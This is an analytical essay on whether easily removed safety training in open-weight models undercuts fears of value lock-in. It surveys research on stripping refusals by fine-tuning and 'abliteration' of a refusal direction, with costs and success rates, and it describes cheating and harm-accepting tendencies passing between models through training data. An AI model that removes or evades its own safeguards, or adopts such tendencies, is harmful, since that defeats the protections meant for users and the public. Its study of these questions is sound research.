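# Does the ease of removing safety training from open-weight models answer the fear of lock-in?

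## What is the objection, and what fear does it answer?

Safety training is the late stage of training in which a developer teaches an AI model to decline some requests and follow the developer's rules of conduct. Some writers fear that this practice will fix one narrow idea of acceptable behaviour into AI systems for a very long time, long after anyone would still choose it. One objection is that people easily and often remove the refusals from models that anyone can download, so the rules cannot be permanent. Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on how companies make and release models, and partly on what it takes for a value to be "locked in".

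### How a model comes to refuse

The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, so anyone who has a copy of them and a computer able to run them has a working copy of the model.

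Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network predicts the next word badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and will usually write the murder if given the opening of a murder scene.

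The developer then trains the base model further to turn it into an assistant. The model learns partly by imitating good answers and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. Safety training is part of this stage. Some companies publish the standards they train towards in a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A model's norms are the standards its behaviour actually follows, which determine what it refuses, how it answers contested questions and whose instructions it puts first.

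Refusal, when a model declines to do what a user asked, is the effect of safety training that users notice most, but it is imprecise. NPR's reporters found, in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that some harmful requests get through while users complain of refusals to innocuous ones.

Suppose a novelist writing about a murder asks a model to describe the killing in close detail. Many models would, but hers declines and offers to end the chapter at the bedroom door. Her request is legal, her purpose is ordinary, and she thinks the rule behind the refusal is wrong.

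The model may still have the ability the novelist wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage when a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. If both accounts are right, the novelist's model can write her scene but has learned to play a character who declines.

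### Closed and open-weight models

What she can do next depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, app or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

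Suppose her model is closed. She can reword the request, explain that it is fiction, or switch to a competitor with looser rules. Clever phrasing sometimes gets the model to comply, but she cannot remove the refusal behaviour itself because she has no access to the weights. The company decides when that behaviour changes, and it can change it for every user of the service. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI did this in 2025, when it returned its model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A company could relax the rule on violent fiction in the same way.

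She can run an open-weight model on her own machine, where the developer cannot monitor her, and switch off any filter the developer supplied with it. She can also change the model itself.

One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning is common, and a hospital might use it to make a model better at reading radiology images. It can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

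Another way is to alter the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes while processing a request. Researchers have identified a component of that activity, called the refusal direction, that is strong when a model refuses, and suppressing it stops most refusals. Enthusiasts edit models so that this component has no effect, which they call abliteration.

The novelist will probably do neither and instead look for a modified model, meaning an open-weight model whose refusals a third party has already removed, often labeled "uncensored". Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a writer with a laptop will be using a smaller model than the best.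 But nobody can take it back from her, because although a developer can always release a closed model's weights later, it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

### What "lock-in" means

*What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, did much to popularize the general idea of lock-in. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool into a form that is very hard to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical reading on an academic blog, calls this picture of "early plasticity, later rigidity" a contentious claim that much of the book's argument depends on.

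MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event after which a single system of values persists for an extremely long time. The main possible cause he identifies is advanced AI. An AI system can make exact copies of itself and doesn't have to age, so a group that built its own values into such systems could preserve those values indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, is not persuaded that immortality brings stability. He observes that software doesn't die either, yet its values often change.

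MacAskill worries both that values could become permanent and about which values those would be. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which the lasting values might be "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective", or might be open-minded and exploratory. MacAskill would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if lock-in is coming anyway, he would push for open-minded values.

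Writers disagree about how strict the definition of lock-in should be. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines it as the point when the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill has since argued that impossibility is the wrong test. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he points out that powerful people might keep society in one shape indefinitely because they won't change their minds, even though they could. He counts such cases among the central cases of lock-in.

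The best definition he knows of comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. On this view, lock-in is a high degree of path dependence, in which a lasting outcome depends on early and possibly accidental choices. For the norms of AI models, a working definition can fall between the two and treat lock-in as a state in which a set of norms persists because changing it has become impossible or too difficult.

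The fear about safety training is that a definition of safe behaviour written by a few companies for early chatbots will still govern much later systems, and that other definitions will never get a serious trial. This fear is narrower than MacAskill's and doesn't depend on a world government or an immortal dictator. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* sets out a version of it. Companies present their model specifications as provisional (OpenAI's covers at most the next three months), yet the behaviour may carry over from one model to the next through training data, company habit, customers' expectations and public opinion. Such defaults could become "hard even to notice as contingent features of reality". In the novelist's case, a rule against close-range violence, perhaps drafted with teenagers on a general chatbot in mind, would limit what her successors can write with AI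 decades later, and few of them would know that anyone had chosen it. If Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* is right that the character companies give their AI systems will have a big effect on society, the damage would extend far beyond fiction.

### The objection as an argument

Makers of modified models were among the first to put the case against a single standard. Eric Hartford, in *uncensored models*, writes that there is no "one true correct alignment", and that even if there were, it need not be OpenAI's. Democrats and Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own, on this view, and a novelist with murderous characters has a legitimate use that aligned models often refuse. Hartford's is mainly a claim about what people ought to have. The objection to the fear of lock-in makes a claim about what they can already get:

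1. A norm is locked in only if those who reject it cannot remove it at a bearable cost.
2. On open-weight models, removal is cheap.
3. Open-weight models are capable enough, and available enough, to matter.

Therefore the norms of safety training are not locked in.

The objection depends on Premise 1 more than it seems to. The premise fits the EA Forum's definition, under which a value that people can still alter is not locked in. It fits MacAskill's later view badly, because if every novelist could remove the rule and hardly any did, the rule might still determine what most AI-assisted fiction looks like. The phrase "those who reject it" also leaves out people who never think about the rule, and the narrower fear is mostly about them. And work that a programmer could manage in a free weekend may be too much for the novelist, unless someone else has done it for her.

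The evidence for premise 2 is strong, at least for refusals. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so defenders can at most hope to make the work onerous. According to an NPR story that WYSU (2026) carried in May, removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible in recent months. However, refusals are only one part of a model's norms. A modified model might write the novelist's murder scene and still follow its original developer's standards on everything else.

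The argument needs premise 3 because the other two premises show only that people can free some models from the rules, possibly models that few people want. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the gap at less than a year. By October 2026 the gap was only a few months, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), although the top eight models on one prominent ranking were all closed. A lag of that size matters very little to the novelist, since last year's model can write a stabbing scene. It matters more to someone whose work needs the best model. As for availability, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b alone was drawing over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

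Those researchers treat easy modification and irreversible spread mainly as hazards, because the same edit that helps a novelist also helps people who want to use a model for fraud or worse. The objection is compatible with this view, since it depends only on removal being possible and widespread. It would hold even if most removals turned out to be harmful.

Each premise leaves questions open. Premise 1 depends on how safety training could entrench one idea of safe behaviour, and on whether a norm counts as locked in when people can change it but seldom do. Premise 2 depends on how easy removal is and on what is left of a model's norms once the refusals are gone. It would also fail in future if developers achieved high tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activity. Premise 3 depends on how modified models reach users and how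 many they reach, on whether removal affects the closed models that most people use, and on whether easy removal could itself end open release. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion still depends on who sets the norms a user meets, because the novelist who escapes one company's norms may come under those of whoever modified or hosts her new model.

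## How could safety training entrench one idea of safe behaviour?

Safety training needs somebody to decide which answers are safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters make this decision. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices between answers and then scores far more answers than people could read. Some developers replace many of the raters with a written rulebook and have another model judge answers against it. If a few dozen raters prefer murder scenes that stop before the killing, or one line in a rulebook favours such scenes, the model learns to stop there for every novelist who uses it.

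### Whose judgement the model learns

Raters are typically crowdworkers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and at least one project favoured those who agreed most with experts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture affects judgements of safety even in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

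Raters' backgrounds may matter less on other questions. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in a series of scenarios, and their leanings were consistent across demographic groups. Some ratings may not reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same answer twice and gave scores 31 points apart, probably because avoiding a risky subject seemed sensible the first time and evasive the second. A reward model trained on such scores would learn a standard that the rater doesn't reliably hold.

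An unrepresentative pool of raters can be a practical or a moral problem, depending on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence, for instance about which answers would hurt people, from raters who have authority to decide. A developer who wants evidence needs a wide range of people so that somebody notices each kind of harm. Raters with authority are like a small legislature and should represent the public they decide for.

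Even a perfectly representative pool of people can choose only among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick their favourite answers to everyday requests from sets written to reflect different values. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 leading models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

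This matters for training because developers usually use models to generate the answers that raters choose between. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. A rater who thinks a grieving user should hear about faith may therefore have no such answer to choose. The models could produce these answers, and did so much more often when Zhang and colleagues asked for four responses reflecting diverse values. Developers can therefore fix the problem, but only if they think to ask for that diversity.

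All of this can happen even if the resulting norm is easy to remove. A company could train a model whose refusals anyone can remove in an afternoon, and then train the next one on the same sort of ratings.

### How training narrows the answers

Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences. The standard method maximises reward while penalising the model for straying from its starting behaviour. Suppose every answer expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than any answer expressing the opposite view, and let β measure how weak the penalty is. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show that the best solution multiplies the odds of the favoured view by at least e^(βΔ). If the model began evenly split and βΔ equals 3, it will express the favoured view at least twenty times as often as the other. A slight majority among raters can produce the gap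 in reward, and if β is large enough, even a tiny gap will make the model almost never express the minority's view.

They tested this by training three models on everyday dilemmas, such as ones that set individual freedom against the wishes of the group, and always rewarding the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question, including those on topics absent from the training. They also became worse at taking the unrewarded side when told to. On most of the questions where they failed to take it, they also could no longer tell which answer expressed it, although the experiment doesn't show that one loss caused the other.

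For a user, this is the difference between a model that closes the bedroom door by default and one that closes it even when she asks it not to. But Dierking and colleagues also found that a little extra training on recognising the two views raised one model's ability to follow either from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. Here the ease of changing weights does answer the fear of lock-in, at least for people who do the retraining. The experiment also concerned cultural values rather than refusals, and its training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many goals.

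Olmo 3 provides evidence from models trained for real use. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the models' training data and intermediate versions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) asked successive versions the same questions sixteen times each and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Value-laden questions were among the worst affected in the version trained to reason at length, which lost 78% of the variety on one set of conversations about contested topics. Most of that version's overall loss came when it was trained to imitate answers from just two other models.

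Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because wrong answers also differ from one another. On one coding test, most of the decline came from eliminating them. The finished assistants also wrote better stories than the base model more than 97% of the time, though their stories were more alike. A novelist might welcome that help with a single chapter but regret the similarity once every other novelist has used it too.

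It is less clear whether different companies' models are converging. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different families gave similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes down to shared phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. It found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for convergence. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real. Not every kind of training narrows a model's answers, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitating examples can raise or lower variety depending on the model and the data, although it cites other work in which training on preferences reduced it.

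### How norms pass from one model to the next

The discussion so far has covered one model at a time, but a norm has to be passed on to successor models to last for decades. Forethought describes four kinds of inertia that could cause this.

The most literal way is direct inertia, in which a model passes on its behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train new models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that earlier models wrote. Much of it consists of worked solutions that developers keep because the answer is correct. An experiment that the Forethought author describes suggests that such data can pass on values as well as skill. Researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, kept only the cases where it hadn't cheated, and trained another model on the reasoning from those cases. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat.

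According to the persona account of training, training a model on an answer teaches it to be the sort of character who would give that answer. Training it on millions of a predecessor's answers would therefore teach it to be that predecessor. Ordinary web text may partly have the same effect, since people constantly write about how ChatGPT or Claude behaves and later models are trained on what they write. The author expects later training to weaken the influence of web text considerably. The author also thinks developers can fairly easily overcome inherited behaviour when it is specific and easy to notice, because they can write training data against it. Broad attitudes would be harder to change.

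Direct inertia can also spread from one company to another. To teach Olmo 3 to handle unsafe requests, its developers reused prompts from an earlier project and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's open-weight model, write the reasoning and answers. The smaller Olmo 3 model's training set included nearly 90,000 such examples. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team then filtered out data that mentioned other developers or contained reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. They evidently knew that norms can come with the data, but this kind of filter would not catch norms they hadn't thought to look for, such as slightly excessive caution about fictional stabbings.

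Copying refusals in this way is unreliable, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites findings that a student model trained on a safe teacher's answers can turn out less safe. Subtler dispositions may transfer more reliably. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one model, one inclined to avoid harm to people and the other to accept it for the sake of a goal. They trained models from other families on the correct answers each version gave to ordinary science and reasoning questions. This training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They tested the students in scenarios where a model running an operation must choose between its target and people's safety. IBM's Granite avoided the harmful choice 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, and 28% after learning from the other.

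The gap remained when a different model rewrote the answers. It also remained after later preference training, which made the students more cautious overall but did not erase their teacher's influence. However, a second pair of teachers had weaker and less consistent effects, and Tang and Yen found no consistent change in refusals.

How far such transfer reaches in practice is uncertain. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer of such preferences through strings of numbers disappears when training adjusts all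 of the student model's weights and not just a small add-on called an adapter. Tang and Yen's student models also used adapters, so their effect might shrink under full training too.

If norms do spread this way, removing refusals from one copy of a model won't stop them. Developers can still use the original to write training data for its successors and for other companies' models. A modified model would interrupt the process only if developers started using it instead. Removal can limit direct inertia, because a developer who dislikes an inherited norm can train it away, but only if they notice it.

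### Companies, customers and the public

Forethought's other three kinds of inertia work through people. Institutional inertia begins once a company has a model specification, because rewriting it means going back to the lawyers, engineers, executives and customers who agreed to the old one. The people who wrote it are proud of it, and the company may have built its training around the document's general approach. Anthropic's relies more on character and OpenAI's more on rules, and either company would find it expensive to switch. A new text might also fail in ways nobody has seen, whereas billions of conversations have already exposed the faults of the existing one.

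The author's most worrying example is a period of very rapid progress, in which AI systems design their own successors and capability doubles every week for two or three months. Supervisors with too many urgent decisions might carry over the last specification, so rules written for a chatbot would govern something far more capable than any human. The author acknowledges that people dispute whether progress will ever be so abrupt. AI might also help rewrite the specification, but Forethought doubts this would make the task easy, partly because "better rules" is a vaguer target than "better performance" and partly because supervisors may not trust an AI to edit the standards it will be held to.

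Users and outside developers also add inertia. OpenAI had trouble retiring GPT-4o because people had grown attached to its manner. Businesses build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests, and if it stopped refusing they would have to add filters themselves. The author compares this to technical standards such as the web's error codes, which persist because so much else relies on them. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) describes a similar progression inside organisations, where repeated use of an AI tool becomes habit, habit shapes how people work, and better alternatives become harder to adopt. This inertia applies only to things people already do with AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet.

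Public expectation is the last of the four, and the one most likely to do some good. If everyone knows that the main chatbots don't favour the government of the day, a government that demanded a loyal one would be visibly breaking a norm, and voters might punish it. The same scrutiny could also block harmless changes, because people may suspect hidden favouritism in any change, as sports fans do when tournament rules are altered. A company that let its chatbot write more graphic murders for novelists might face headlines about violence and decide that helping them wasn't worth the bad publicity. Overall, the author still expects this inertia to protect good norms more than bad ones, but considers its strength undetermined. It would weaken if more companies trained leading models and users got used to variety.

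All three would still operate even if changing the weights took five minutes and cost nothing. They depend on what companies are willing to risk and what customers and voters will tolerate, and the people involved may never think about weights.

### A loop between models and their users

In the channels described so far, people's values stay the same while the models' norms persist. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider what happens if the models change people's values too. A model learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back authoritatively. The users become more confident in those beliefs, and the next model learns from their increased confidence. For safety norms, the equivalent would be a generation of raters who grew up with chatbots that never describe a killing in close detail, and who mark down any answer that does.

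The formal model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user makes private observations, combines them with what the AI reports, and passes the resulting belief back to the AI, which pools everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each user mistakenly treats the broadcast as independent evidence, even though it already contains that user's own earlier opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice, then again on the next round.

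Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users. When that product is 1 or less, new observations outweigh the recycled confidence, and everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the observations, and the group becomes very confident in a wrong answer. With a hundred users and one AI, this happens if both weights are slightly more than 0.1. The threshold is less alarming for millions of users than it looks, because people usually give each opinion less weight as the group gets bigger.

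Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with a hundred artificial users, all run on a small OpenAI model. The users repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was really summarising their own views. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The group's opinions bunched together near one end of the scale on all four topics. On one of them, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the users started in two camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds.

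The evidence from real conversations was more mixed. The team measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what 167,062 people wrote during about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three points when an updated version replaced an older one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

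They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. Something else may have changed at the same time, so they want randomised experiments to find out. Their simulated users could also get new facts only from the authority, whereas real people can check other sources. And a loss of variety in what people type to a chatbot is very different from a belief that nobody can change.

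The feedback loop between models and users doesn't depend on weights that resist change, because developers replace the model at every turn and the belief survives in the users. Personalised models wouldn't necessarily break the loop either; Qiu and colleagues argue that they would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A novelist who runs a downloaded model on her own laptop does escape the loop, because a fixed copy learns nothing from her (λ₁ falls to zero). For everyone still using the company's service, the only change is that N, the number of users, falls by one.

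## How cheaply can refusals be removed?

Premise 2 of the objection is that removing safety training from open-weight models is cheap. Since 2023, researchers have reported costs for removing refusals that range from under twenty cents to about $4,400. These costs are hard to compare directly because the models differ greatly in size and each team counted refusals differently.

### The first prices

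The lowest price for removing refusals comes from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI let customers fine-tune it on their own examples through its service, without giving them the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used the service to train the model on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples or fewer also removed most of the safety training from a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The researchers tested both models on 330 requests, covering eleven kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had a stronger model judge how harmful the answers were.

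Qi and colleagues also found that people can weaken a model's safety training by accident. When they fine-tuned the two models on ordinary, harmless data, both became more willing to answer harmful requests, though the change was smaller than with deliberate removal. A school that adapts a model into a tutor might lose some of its refusals without noticing. This counts against the fear of lock-in in a way that deliberate removal doesn't, because a norm that people can weaken unintentionally is not very firmly fixed. OpenAI could screen the data its customers uploaded or close its fine-tuning service, but Meta had no such control over copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

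In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that removing the refusals from a much larger model took less than $200 and one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2's chat version and a model called Mixtral. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Meta had invested heavily in its safety training.

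The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified one refused five (0.6%). Software counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and a person then read the modified model's answers to catch any it had missed. The team also asked about copyright, which the fine-tuning had not covered, and the overall refusal rate was still only 1.9%. The fine-tuning seems to have removed a general tendency to refuse, not just refusals on the subjects it covered. The model's scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

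### A single component

These experiments showed that refusals are easy to remove but did not explain why. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied thirteen open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had a single refusal direction, which was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones.

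A component like that might accompany refusal without causing it. For example, it could register that a request is dangerous while another part of the network produced the refusal. To rule this out, the researchers suppressed the component. Models that had refused nearly all of a hundred harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers, so the component was necessary for refusal. The researchers also added the component while the models were reading harmless requests, and the models refused those too, so it was also sufficient. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

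This result suggested that safety training is shallow. Arditi and colleagues could disable refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model with less than $5 of computing, and their modified models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. If training had changed how a model handles violence or crime throughout the network, removing the refusals would have damaged a great deal else. The original models already had the ability to answer, as the persona account of training would predict. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) cites another argument for shallowness, which is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

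The 2024 result was less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the modified version of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model complied with 78%, up from 8.5%. The modified version of the largest Llama 2 complied with only 4.4% under Meta's default safety instructions and 62.9% without them. The second figure is more relevant for people who control their own copy, since they can omit the instructions, but even then the model gave no harmful answer to more than a third of the requests. Arditi and colleagues are also unsure what the component represents. They call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but say it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

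They also warned that the finding might not hold for larger models. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite later researchers who found that refusal involves several components. If larger models spread refusal across more components, removing it might become more expensive, and premise 2 would weaken with each generation.

### Larger and newer models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested whether model size makes a difference, using ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of requests about biological weapons. With their safeguards removed, Llama models complied with as many as 95%. The researchers don't give a price, but they judge that removal took relatively little computing at every size.

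The larger models did know more. The team tested knowledge separately, with multiple-choice questions on related subjects that were harmless enough for models to answer even with their safeguards in place. The smallest Llama got about 55% right and the largest about 85%, and removing the safeguards made little difference to either score. The team then roughly estimated how much dangerous help a model could give by multiplying the share of requests it complied with by the share of questions it got right. If both of those models complied with 95% of requests, the smaller would score about 0.52 (0.95 × 0.55) and the larger about 0.81. Most of the original models, with their safeguards intact, scored below 0.05. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores before and after removal its safety gap, and it widened with size in both families.

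The measure is crude, since a model guessing at random among four answers would get 25% of the questions right, but it does show that larger models make more knowledge available once their refusals are removed. Removing refusals was not noticeably harder in larger models. This is bad news for anyone relying on refusals to prevent misuse, but it supports the objection to the fear of lock-in, because that objection depends on removal still working as models improve.

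Hadetskyi and colleagues tested larger models and got less uniform results. They work for Cracken AI, a company that wants models for authorised security testing, where refusals get in the way of legitimate work, so they tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. They used 24 open-weight models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to one trillion in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The whole study took about 600 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one chip running for 600 hours.

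On the researchers' own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. The modified model still refused every request for explicit content, 88% of requests for misinformation and 75% of those about violence. On a second test, which the researchers assembled from established benchmarks, refusals of requests about cybercrime fell only from 88% to 51%. The first test's questions were probably closer to those the researchers had used to modify the model. They found that the further a request was from those questions, the less likely the modified model was to answer it.

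Selective removal matters to the argument about lock-in because most people who dislike one rule don't want to abolish all of them. A novelist might want the stabbing scene and still be glad that her software won't explain how to poison someone. The Kimi K2 experiment suggests that people can sometimes edit a model's norms rule by rule, though imprecisely. Refusals of misinformation, which nobody had targeted, fell by 24 points on the second test. The novelist would also have to find somebody who had selectively removed refusals for fiction. The other downloadable modified versions of Kimi K2 refuse between 0 and 20% of requests on every subject the researchers tested.

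Hadetskyi and colleagues class twelve of the 24 models as highly susceptible to the same treatment, seven as partly susceptible and five as resistant. Size predicted the effect poorly. Refusals fell by up to 39 points in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by 1.4 in a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and they did not change in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. On average, refusals about cybercrime fell by only 15.5 points.

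The method of safety training predicted these differences best. Models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers tended to lose the most refusals. Architecture also mattered somewhat. Many recent large models are divided into "experts", sections of the network of which only a few are active at a time. These models lost fewer refusals on average, perhaps because refusal is spread across many sections. The results for the two designs overlapped considerably, however, and Kimi K2 itself is built from experts.

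The researchers applied one technique in a fixed way so that they could compare models, but someone who wants to remove a particular model's refusals can adjust the method until it works. They note that other tools do remove Mistral-Large's refusals, though on all subjects at once. The results for the five resistant models therefore don't show that their refusals are permanent. They are evidence that removal can take more skill and more attempts, and that selective removal may not be possible on some models.

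The best recent evidence on a leading model comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026), which reported on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure came from a version whose weights Anthropic had edited, according to the blogger Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. The original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited version refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

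GLM-5.3 is a hard test for premise 2 because it was close to the state of the art. The US government's AI evaluation centre, CAISI, called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks after launch, saying it needed to finish evaluating and hardening the model. Other people still posted modified versions within days of the weights' release. As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are unsafe. That is a good reason to be wary of its policy conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt the removal figures, which are in line with what researchers without that interest found on other models.

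At least some of the modified models that the public can download work about as well as those researchers produce. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, ran a pilot test that asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were publicly available versions modified by third parties, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Unmodified models did not reliably refuse either. Across the whole pilot, only 57% of answers were full refusals, even though the testers never rephrased or repeated a request.

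### Compared with the cost of training

Anthropic spent $4,400 on GLM-5.3. That is less than 1/20,000 of $100 million, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs more than $100 million to develop. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues likewise described fine-tuning as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than creating a model.

It would be fairer, though, to compare the cost of removing refusals with the cost of safety training alone, because most of the money spent on a model buys abilities that the person removing refusals wants to keep. Qi and colleagues give some idea of that ratio. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, and a hundred or fewer were enough to undo it. The single-component result may explain the imbalance. A developer has to teach a model to recognise every sort of request it should decline, from forged prescriptions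 to car bombs. If all of those refusals depend on the same few components, someone removing them doesn't have to deal with each sort of request separately.

It is hard to say whether removal is getting cheaper. The price for a 70-billion-parameter model fell from just under $200 in 2023 to under $5 in 2024, but with a different technique, and the $4,400 for GLM-5.3 in 2026 was for a much bigger model. All these figures cover computing and, in the case of Lermen and colleagues, generating training data, but not the wages of the skilled people who did the work. Comparing Anthropic's two estimates suggests how much skill is worth, since an experienced team would save almost three-quarters of the computing bill.

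Premise 1 requires only that people who reject a norm can afford the cost of removal, and one team can do the work once and let everyone copy the result. A cost of $4,400 split among a thousand people who download the model is $4.40 each. So cost is a serious obstacle only for models that few people want to modify.

### Running the model, and judging what it writes

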